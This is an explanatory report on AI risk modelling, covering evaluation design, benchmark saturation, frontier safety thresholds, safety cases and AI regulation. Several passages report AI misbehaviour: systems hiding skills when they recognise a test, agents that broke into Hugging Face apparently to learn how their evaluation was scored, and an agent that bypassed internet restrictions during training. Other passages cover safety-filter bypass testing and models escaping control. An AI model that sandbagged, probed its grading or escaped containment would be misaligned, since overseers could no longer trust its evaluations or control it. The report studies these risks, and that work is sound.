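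An analyst who varies one parameter at a time would undervalue a test that informs several correlated parameters. If the estimates for two steps are each uncertain by a factor of 2, their product is uncertain by a factor of 2.7 when the errors are independent, but by a factor of 4 when one underlying skill determines both steps. A test of that skill would narrow both estimates.

Real risk models may not have such an obvious target. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues compared the distribution of total harm with the distribution after fixing one factor at a time. Across the nine scenarios, the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage contributed similar amounts of uncertainty.

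That result depends on the input ranges, which came mostly from simulated experts. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, which suggests that quantities deserve attention first. Sensitivity analysis can only rank the uncertainty that people report, so a parameter will look unimportant if everyone is overconfident about it. Murray and colleagues checked whether each of their nine human experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so for some experts the two were barely related.

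The experts' answers can also show whether a benchmark is worth running. One expert gave the same estimate for a parameter whichever benchmark task the AI system could solve. Before building a test, testers can ask experts what they would estimate if systems failed it and what they would estimate if systems passed. If the two estimates are nearly the same, the test can't reduce uncertainty about the parameter.

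### The value of information

Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that the value of information should determine which experiments to run. This value is the amount by which a test is expected to improve the outcome of a decision. A test can narrow the estimate of a parameter and still not be worth running, because the decision may be the same whatever the result.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, in which case releasing it unprotected would cause $50 million in harm. A safeguard costs $10 million and removes the harm completely. (These figures are invented.) Without a test, the developer compares two options:

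- release without the safeguard: 0.3 × 50 = $15 million in expected harm;
- install the safeguard: $10 million.

Without a test, the better choice is to install the safeguard, at a cost of $10 million. With a perfect test, the developer would install it only if the system was dangerous, at an expected cost of 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million. Perfect information is therefore worth $10 million − $3 million = $7 million.

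A real test makes mistakes. Say that it catches 80% of dangerous systems and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. The chance of an alarm is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31

After an alarm, the probability that the system is dangerous is 0.24 ÷ 0.31, or about 77%. Expected harm without the safeguard would be about $39 million, so the developer installs it. If there is no alarm, the probability of danger is 0.06 ÷ 0.69, or about 8.7%. Expected harm is then $4.3 million, less than the cost of the safeguard, so the developer releases the system without it. The expected cost of following the test is

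0.31 × 10 + 0.06 × 50 = 3.1 + 3.0 = $6.1 million

The test is worth 10 − 6.1 = $3.9 million. If it costs more than that to build and run, including the cost of any delay, the developer should install the safeguard and skip the test.

The test's value falls quickly as it catches fewer dangerous systems. If it catches only half of them, it is worth $0.3 million. At 45% it is worth nothing, because the developer should install the safeguard even when there is no alarm. A test can also do damage if the developer trusts it too much. If it catches 40% of dangerous systems but the developer acts as though it catches 80%, the expected cost is $10.9 million, more than if nobody had run the test.

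A test can also lose its value when the potential harm is severe. If a dangerous system would cause $500 million in harm, the expected harm after a "no alarm" result is still about $43 million. The developer should pay for the safeguard whatever the result, so the 80% test is worthless, although perfect information would still be worth $7 million. A test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous systems to change the decision. So for the worst harms, a cheap safeguard can be a better investment than a mediocre evaluation.

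### Matching tasks to the scenario

Lukošiūtė and Swanda warn that researchers can spend years on a capability that attackers have no use for. Their example is research on adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that an AI system misidentifies them. More than 7,700 papers on the topic cite one founding paper from 2013. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda note a striking absence of documented cases of attackers using the mathematical version of this technique to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

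They recommend analysing a misuse before building a test for it. They tried this on a case that AI developers had reported, in which attackers ask an ordinary chat assistant for help with small technical jobs. They wrote 100 requests based on techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, phrased as a working programmer might phrase them, and also wrote versions that stated the malicious purpose. They then tested three of the leading AI models of the time.

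| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered blunt requests from HarmBench, an existing test | 8% | 13% | 34% |
| Answered requests that stated a malicious purpose | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Answered realistically worded requests | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| Gave a correct answer to realistically worded requests | 55% | 52% | 33% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 92% of HarmBench's requests for help with hacking, but only 7% of requests with realistic wording. HarmBench's requests state criminal intent openly, which few criminals would do, so a tester who used only HarmBench would overestimate how often the model refuses realistic requests.

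Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate despite the high rate of answers, because the assistants sped up known techniques without making attacks much cheaper or allowing many more of them, and users still needed technical knowledge. They reached this rating by judgement rather than calculation, and it is now dated. Their 100 requests did not cover getting into a network or moving between computers. Newer AI agents can carry out steps themselves, and the title of RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* is nearly the opposite of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's conclusion about beginners.

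There is still a gap between tests and real risk. In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos family of models, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. It found a large, real jump in the models' ability to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It was unclear whether the models had also become much better at finding flaws in real software, because the number of reported flaws had risen sharply but so had spending on the search.

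Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that limited resources force researchers to choose what to test. They are responding to the objection that nobody can predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. A developer can combine the two approaches by running broad benchmarks that need few resources on every system and reserving more resource-intensive tests for the parameters that matter most in a risk model.

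Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks for their relevance to the scenario, their acceptance by researchers and top scores well below the maximum. They judged acceptance by signs such as citations and appearances on leaderboards. They excluded benchmarks scored by an AI model because a change to that model would make old scores incomparable with new ones.

Two of these criteria, wide acceptance and room for higher scores, conflict. A benchmark takes time to gather citations, and AI systems improve in the meantime, so by the time researchers widely accept a benchmark, AI systems may already score close to the maximum.

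### Leaving room at the top

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's risk models, became saturated within months of the models' publication. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of its tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% later that year. A digest of Anthropic's results by hugobowne lists single-attempt success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Huang, in the newsletter *Agentic AI*, adds that Anthropic ran 35 of the tasks and now calls the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative".

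As a result, wherever a parameter in the SaferAI models depends on Cybench, every leading system is now at the far end of the experts' curve, so two systems of very different skill get the same estimate. For these parameters, the estimates for a system that solves every Cybench task were hypothetical in 2025 but now apply to existing systems.

BountyBench is harder to place because it has three kinds of task. *BountyBench* (2025) reports that the best agents, given up to three attempts, scored 12.5% at detecting an unknown flaw, 67.5% at exploiting a given one and 90% at patching one. Murray and colleagues cite 12.5% as the top score, which matches only the detection result. For a modeller who wants to know whether gangs can exploit flaws that others have already found, the relevant score is 67.5%, which has much less room to rise.

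No BountyBench scores for the leading AI systems of 2026 seem to be public. Vaughan (2026) still quoted the original figures in June, and a copy of the results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* lists ten systems, as the original study did. Since Cybench scores rose from 20% to 100% in a year, the 2025 figures are probably a poor guide to what current systems can do. Running the benchmark on them would be a cheap way to update the SaferAI models.

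Harder tests are also becoming less useful. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which an AI system must reproduce known flaws in real software. Huang reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% on it and Claude Mythos Preview 83%. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that CyberGym's main level is already saturated, because developers optimise for a fixed public test and some of the remaining failures don't clearly show what a system can't do. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), evaluations meant to last for years now saturate in months.

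A designer can estimate how long a new benchmark will remain hard enough to be useful. UK AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they take people, and tracks the length of task that AI systems complete 80% of the time. The Decoder reports that the institute first estimated that this length doubled about every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. If a benchmark's hardest tasks are eight times as long as those that current systems can manage, systems would reach them after three doublings, which take 24 months at the slower rate but only about 14 at the faster one. At the faster rate, a benchmark that takes six months to build would be useful for about eight months. Even this may be optimistic, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the faster trend.

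Graded scoring also helps because it shows testers progress on tasks that no system completes, whereas a pass-or-fail score would show none until the first success. Vaughan describes ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University published in May 2026. It uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and splits each attack into 16 checkpoints, from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the program.

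### Whole chains and full effort

Testing skills separately can show which step of an attack AI has made easier, but not whether a system can carry out the steps in sequence. Suppose a system passes each of five separate tests 80% of the time. If the steps were independent, it would complete the whole chain in about 33% of runs. A success rate of 50% on the full chain would mean that successes tend to go together, and a rate of 15% would mean that small errors early on cause failures later. Testers need to test both the separate skills and the full chain, because a risk model that multiplies the separate scores would be wrong at either rate.

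Cyber ranges built to the previous year's design are mostly passive, in that nobody tries to stop the intruder. RAND recommends adding active defenders. RAND also saw one AI model save time and money by building on a break-in that a different model had left half finished. Real networks often contain the remains of old attacks, but a tester who resets the network before every run would never see a model use them.

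How hard the tester tries also affects the score. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that the software around an AI model in a test is only one of many set-ups an attacker might use, and perhaps not the best. Anthropic ran two versions of ExploitBench, with three trials of each, and gave every model up to 300 turns. In the second version, extra messages encouraged a model to use its remaining turns if it stopped too early. The benchmark has checks against cheating, such as repeating an exploit under randomised conditions so that a memorised answer will not work.

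The number of attempts matters just as much. A system that solves a puzzle on 10% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30. AI World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 100% on Cybench with 30 attempts per puzzle, whereas hugobowne's digest reports 100% with a single attempt. Murray and colleagues asked their experts to imagine a system that solves a task more than nine times out of ten, so only the single-attempt figure can be used with their curves.

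The test budget for each scenario should be at least as large as the attacker's budget in that scenario. An amateur with $1,000 can't pay for thousands of long runs, but a state can, and it may need only one success. If testers can't afford to match that budget, they should treat the score as a lower bound.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters if the system behaves differently as a result, for example by hiding a skill or following rules it would otherwise break. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe listed it among their concerns about benchmark data. Awareness of a test can also cause harm directly, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to find out how their evaluation was scored.

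In the earlier example, a test that caught 80% of dangerous systems was worth $3.9 million. If some dangerous systems recognised the test and hid their abilities, so that the test caught only 50%, it would lose almost all of that value. The developer might not notice, because a system that hides a skill gets the same score as one that lacks it.

Evaluators can check whether a system performs differently when a task looks like a test by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names or a file that contains the answer. Suppose the system succeeds in 40 of 100 runs with these signs and 60 of 100 without them. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 34. The modeller should then use the higher rate and widen the range around it, because an even more realistic version might raise the rate further.

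If the two rates are equal, the result is harder to interpret, because the system may behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. Testers can read its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a system may recognise a test without mentioning it. As realistic tests get harder to build, a modeller may have to include the probability of hidden ability as a separate parameter instead of assuming it is zero.

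### Reporting what failed

Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants were concerned about under-reporting and the lack of a standard format, which makes it hard to compare results from different organisations. They saw better reporting standards as a useful step the field could take soon. At a minimum, a modeller needs the number of attempts, the budget for each, which safeguards were on, and how the unsuccessful runs failed. If a run failed because a defender noticed the intruder, that affects a particular step in the risk model, but a failure caused by a network crash gives no information about the AI system.

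The modeller also needs an interval around the score. The 12.5% on BountyBench detection corresponds to 5 of 40 tasks. If those tasks are a fair sample of similar flaws, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 26%. A modeller who enters 12.5% as an exact value leaves that fivefold uncertainty out of the simulation.

Recording cost is also useful because it affects how many attempts an attacker can make. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2024 METR analysis, which found that where both people and AI could do a task, AI did it for about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour. They also ask testers to compare AI with what attackers can already do without it, though their own test compared only AI models with each other. Anthropic gets some of these comparisons by entering Claude in hacking competitions for people, which range from contests for schoolchildren to events for experts and often last several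 days.

### Choosing the kind of test

By choosing benchmarks over red-teaming and uplift studies, SaferAI's modellers gave up realism for low cost. Cyber ranges lie in between.

| Method | Cost | Realism | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Low for each new system | Low: separate tasks, usually without opponents | The test is of little use once the best systems solve nearly everything |
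| Cyber range | Medium: someone has to build and maintain a network | Medium: long chains of steps, but rarely active defenders | As for a benchmark, though long chains may last longer |
| Red-teaming | High: each system needs experts' time | Medium to high, depending on the experts and their access | The findings apply to one system and its current safeguards |
| Uplift study | Highest: many people for days or weeks | High for what people achieve with AI, lower if the task is a substitute | The results apply to the AI systems that participants used |

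Testers can rerun a benchmark on a new AI system within days, until the benchmark is saturated. An uplift study can't be saturated in this way, but it needs new participants for each new system. The laboratory trial of beginners, for example, took eight weeks and tested the AI systems of mid-2025, which newer ones had replaced by the time the results appeared. Cyber ranges can also become saturated quickly. According to a headline in The Decoder, a new version of Claude Mythos is the first AI model to complete all of UK AISI's simulated attacks.

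Some uplift studies are impossible to run; Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can recruit a state's best hackers and have them attack real espionage targets with and without AI. Uplift studies also cannot measure a system that does not exist yet, but experts can estimate what would follow if a future system solved every task in a benchmark.

Uplift studies and benchmarks are more useful together. If researchers run both on the same AI system, they get one measured point on a curve that otherwise consists of expert guesses. They can correct the curve at that point and keep using the benchmark for later systems. This would make the most sense for a parameter with a very large effect in the sensitivity analysis, since one uplift study may cost as much as many benchmarks.

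### From threat model to test, and back

In one public example, Rodriguez and colleagues chose what to measure by using a threat model to find bottlenecks in attacks. As Murray and colleagues describe it, a step counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack. In a smaller example, Lukošiūtė and Swanda built a test for misuse of chat assistants because developers had reported such misuse and existing benchmarks, which concentrated on agents acting alone, did not cover it well.

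Several of SaferAI's scenarios depend on deceiving people, but its modellers found no suitable benchmark for this ability and left the gap for later work. A stronger example than any of these would be a developer that dropped or replaced a test because a sensitivity analysis showed that the parameter it informed hardly affected the risk estimate.

The last step is to put the result back into the risk model. In the invented ransomware example, experts gave gangs with AI a 50% chance of gaining administrator rights. Suppose that this estimate carries the weight of 10 observations, 5 of them successes, and that an AI agent then gains administrator rights in 14 of 20 runs on a cyber range. Counting every run as a full observation would give 19 successes in 30, or 63%. But a simulated network is easier than a defended company, so the team might count each run as only a quarter of an observation.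 The runs then add 3.5 successes in 5 trials, and the new estimate is

(5 + 3.5) ÷ (10 + 5) ≈ 0.57

At a quarter weight, expected harm rises from $75.6 million to about $86 million a year, and the standard deviation of the estimate shrinks only from 0.15 to 0.12. At full weight, harm would rise to about $96 million and the standard deviation would fall to 0.09. The choice of a quarter is a judgement, so the team should publish it with the result. If most of the remaining doubt is about how well the simulated network represents a real one, another 20 runs on the same range will not reduce that doubt, and the money would be better spent on adding defenders.

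## How do risk estimates become thresholds and release decisions?

A better risk estimate protects people only if a developer acts on it. Most large AI developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on severe risks that sets out how they will act on such estimates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks, of which nine contain capability thresholds and nine set conditions for halting a release.

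Developers generally follow an if-then rule. A developer sets a threshold by describing a capability that would be dangerous without extra protection, then tests each new AI model for it. If the model has reached the threshold, or the developer can't rule that out, the developer must have safeguards in place before continuing. These include filters on dangerous requests, checks on who gets access, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy.

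OpenAI applied its rule in August 2026 to Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, because of new test results and experts' assessments, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at its "High" level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. It named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and limited access to the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

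### What the thresholds say

The table shortens the wording of three developers' thresholds.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
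| New biological or chemical weapons | Replaces the scarce experts needed for weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work without people | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and use of software flaws. Critical: does this alone against many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
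| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with the past |

Only Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds in terms of expected harm, so only its thresholds directly require a risk model. However, it does not put a number on "severe". The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's biological help with the tools of 2021, Anthropic compares help with new weapons to a world with the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind assumes a world without generative AI.

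Anthropic has changed its approach the most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless it had measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pause if it could not put the required measures in place in time. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that developers provide "a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, but it does not specify in advance which test results would decide this. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months.

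OpenAI's rule also involves judgement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal duties, describes the decision about a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI's tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed it. According to OpenAI (2026), the foundation of its approach is still the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this is "not much of a commitment" because the framework's sections on safeguards do not address the level of assurance.

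Developers can also stop for reasons outside their thresholds. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic (2026) had said in April that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, so a pause need not mean that a model has crossed a threshold.

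### Should the risk estimate decide?

A risk threshold sets a maximum level of harm, for example a number of expected deaths a year. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and basing release decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues follow this division in their risk model.

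There is a good case for basing release decisions directly on the risk estimate. People care about harm, and capability is only a rough guide to it. Two models with the same hacking score pose very different risks if one is available to everyone and the other only to fifty vetted companies. A limit on harm also makes it possible to compare cyberattacks with epidemics, and it stays useful when models saturate a benchmark.

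But the estimates are very uncertain. In SaferAI's ransomware model, the 95th percentile was about 200 times the 5th. If the limit lay between them, a developer could argue that the risk was above or below it. The developer would also have money at stake and supply many of the inputs. Outsiders can rerun a test, but they have no comparable way to check an expert's guess about how many criminals will adopt a tool.

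Under the indirect approach, a regulator might allow an AI system to add at most $100 million in expected harm a year. Suppose that experts' estimates put the added harm at $40 million for a system that scores 20% on a benchmark, $90 million at 40% and $160 million at 60%. Interpolating gives a capability threshold at

40 + 20 × (100 − 90) ÷ (160 − 90) ≈ 43%

If the true harm is twice as high at every score, the threshold should have been 24%. The uncertainty therefore affects where the threshold is set instead of the release decision. This is still an improvement, because people can debate the threshold before anyone has a finished product to sell. They can also build in a margin, for instance by setting the threshold at 24% from the start.

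### A common threshold for cyberattack

Anterola and colleagues try to turn risk estimates into thresholds for the whole industry. They want a common minimum threshold that outsiders can check, so that no developer gains by choosing a weaker one. They calculate expected harm much as SaferAI does, then add up what AI contributes across ten attack pathways.

In their baseline, criminals make 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords by phishing. One in ten succeeds, at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of these succeed:

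0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The ten pathways together add $67.9 billion a year if anyone can send requests to the model over the internet through a public API. Anterola and colleagues multiply this figure by a number that depends on how the model is released and on the type of attacker.

| Release | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
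| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage threshold for a catastrophe in California's law SB 53. To get below it, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of that from a public API. In the table, vetting users achieves this but safety filters don't. The comparison is loose because the law counts damage from a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from millions of small frauds.

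Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose almost all the inputs themselves. They adjusted the baseline pathways to add up to the $500 billion estimate of yearly harm from cybercrime, and they did not base the multipliers on measurements. They also leave out AI's help to defenders. If defenders prevented three-quarters of the added harm from phishing, common malware, invoice fraud and small-scale ransomware, the total added harm would still be $30.7 billion.

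A larger problem is that the calculation applies the higher success rates only to new attempts. If existing attackers used the same AI, phishing alone would cost another $16 billion, because 12% of the original 80 million attempts would succeed instead of 10%. Applying the higher rates to existing attempts on the six pathways where AI raises the success rate adds $96.5 billion and brings the total to about $164 billion.

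The total also depends little on the capability being tested. Anterola and colleagues still get $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated 32-step network attack. A public model would exceed the $1 billion limit whether or not it passed this test, so the limit can't be used to set a threshold on it.

A model would cross the lowest level of the proposed threshold when its rate of completing the 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). The threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. The budget matters because success rises with the number of tokens, so a model that fails every run might succeed with more. Of two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs, while Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5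 as High and added safeguards, whereas Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross. If both companies had used the proposed threshold, both models would have triggered extra safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But one success is enough to meet this requirement, since the 95% interval for 1 success in 10 runs starts at 0.25%. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs, so two laboratories testing it could easily reach opposite verdicts. Requiring the interval to start above 5% would be more stable. Mythos Preview's later result would pass this rule, with an interval from 26% to 88%, but GPT-5.5 would not, because its interval starts at 2.5%.

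### Biological weapons and automated research

Anterola and colleagues could not set a threshold for biological weapons that developers could apply now, because they found no test that covers the whole attack, has been validated by several organisations and leaves room for higher scores. They instead describe a threshold that could be used once experts have estimated AI's effect on each stage of an attack. It would be crossed if the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in the chance of success exceeded a preset level, such as a doubling. The increase would have to come from the stages that now hold attackers back, since better planning alone may change little.

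Under this rule, a model can cross the threshold because experts are unsure. Suppose their median estimate is a 1.3-fold increase and the simulated results are lognormal. With a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, the 90th percentile is 1.7 and the model stays below the threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the 90th percentile is 2.2 and the model crosses it. This caution may be sensible for a risk of this size, but it gives developers a reason to prefer experts who sound certain.

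Automated AI research has no single path to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of progress instead. They start from the wording of Anthropic and OpenAI. Doubling the pace for a year yields one extra year of progress. So does a fivefold pace kept up for three months, which is how they read OpenAI's "several months":

(2 − 1) × 12 months = (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

The paper proposes the fivefold version of the threshold as the common minimum and measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores it reads from a chart in Anthropic's documentation are 161 for Mythos Preview and 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4, so the threshold was not crossed.

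The two versions agree only in those two cases. A developer that progressed at four times the old pace for a whole year would gain three extra years of progress without ever crossing the fivefold threshold. The test is also late by design, because it measures progress made before the model being tested existed. A sudden jump could also have another cause, such as a large purchase of computing power. Since July, Anthropic has required progress to be twice as fast as both the pace it would expect and the fastest extended pace it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

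### The dispute over marginal risk

Holding back an AI system prevents little harm if a rival already offers a similar one, because attackers can use that instead. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that in February 2026 the company said it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) describes a similar allowance from a year earlier, under which OpenAI may change its requirements if another laboratory releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

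If releases are judged by how much risk they add to what already exists, each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose each developer may add up to 5% to the existing risk. After 15 releases, the risk can more than double (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08) even if every developer follows the rule. Two developers can also each justify their own system by citing the other's. If either system alone would cause $100 million in harm, and both together $105 million, withdrawing one prevents only $5 million in harm, even though withdrawing both would prevent all $105 million.

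The argument for marginal risk also works much better for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal needs only one good AI system, so similar systems can replace one another. But if two developers each run a system with an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. The second developer adds almost as much risk as the first, so the existence of the first system doesn't justify running the second.

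Anthropic has set some limits on its use of the argument. It promises to state when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. When the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

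The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make future coordination harder. In a second post, thezvi adds that the company can change the policy at any time, so it works only as far as people trust the company. The limits described above do constrain Anthropic, but they govern how it makes and explains a decision more than how much risk it may accept. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's use of the tools available in 2021, at least keeps the comparison from shifting over time. A common minimum threshold would go further because no developer could cite a rival's lower standard, but someone would have to enforce it.

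### From a risk model to a safety case

When a developer has to make a strong argument instead of passing a fixed test, the result resembles a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misaligned models (those with goals their developers did not intend) into eight claims. Several correspond to the parts of the earlier formula for loss of control:

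- Whether a model is able to cause the harm: models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- Whether it would try: severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.
- Whether anyone would stop it: safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment exists.

Another claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient. This claim addresses missing paths, as the leak term does in a risk model. A risk model can supply a probability for each claim and show which claim matters most to the conclusion. The safety case has to justify those probabilities.

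Anthropic gives four lines of support for its claim about hidden misalignment, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. None supports a verdict stronger than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but the overall verdict is "very unlikely". Combining them into a stronger verdict is valid only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose the chance that a model is misaligned starts at 20%, a safe model is three times as likely as a misaligned one to pass each of two checks, and the model passes both. If the results are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to 2.7%. If a misaligned model that passes one check would always pass the other, perhaps because it recognises tests, the second result adds nothing and the chance falls only to 7.7%.

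Tests of safeguards provide evidence about whether an attack can get through. Anterola and colleagues split their release multiplier into five parts:

s = A × C × T × D + L

A is the share of attackers who get access, C is the share of the model's capability still available to them, T is how much they can use it, D is the chance that monitoring misses them, and L is the leakage by other routes, such as stolen weights. With invented values of A = 0.05, C = 0.8, T = 0.5, D = 0.2 and L = 0.001, s is 0.005. If a test shows that monitoring misses attackers twice as often as expected, s rises to 0.009. Perfect monitoring would lower s only to 0.001, because monitoring doesn't prevent leakage by other routes.

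A test in which nobody gets past a filter is weaker evidence than it looks. After 300 failed attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The developer must therefore also show that it would notice and block someone who keeps trying.

Results also depend on the testers' skill. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the company's biological weapons filters. Anthropic compared the system with bug bounties held between April and September 2026, which rewarded outsiders for finding weaknesses in the filters. In October it said the system had met its goal of at least matching the participants' combined findings. A test that finds no weaknesses is therefore stronger evidence than before that the filters are sound,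 though a state's experts may still be better at finding them than the system or the bounty participants.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. A case written just before release comes too late if an agent bypasses its internet restrictions during training, as one of OpenAI's did that month. Because the developer can't test the finished model before training, it would have to argue from earlier models and the strength of its containment, then recheck the argument as training continues.

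At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a case is good enough. The policy requires outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. The oversight trust can request a review in other cases.

### What the law asks

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to state-of-the-art evaluations of their models (Measure 3.2) and to risk modelling with methods that are at least state of the art (Measure 3.3). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of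 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, developers must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three cyber tiers, and the description of the third matches OpenAI's Critical level word for word. When OpenAI classified Astra as a Critical model in September, the May version of the framework had no cyber tier above Astra's level.

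California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for setting a weak threshold. New York's RAISE Act uses a similar definition of catastrophe, based on 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

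The EU's Code doesn't define "state of the art", so developers can read it in at least two ways. It could mean the best published method, which for cyberattack would be something like SaferAI's models, with explicit scenarios, a baseline, ranges for each parameter and a stated link from test results to harm. It could also mean whatever leading developers currently do, which would let them set their own standard, much as marginal risk lets them set their own baseline.

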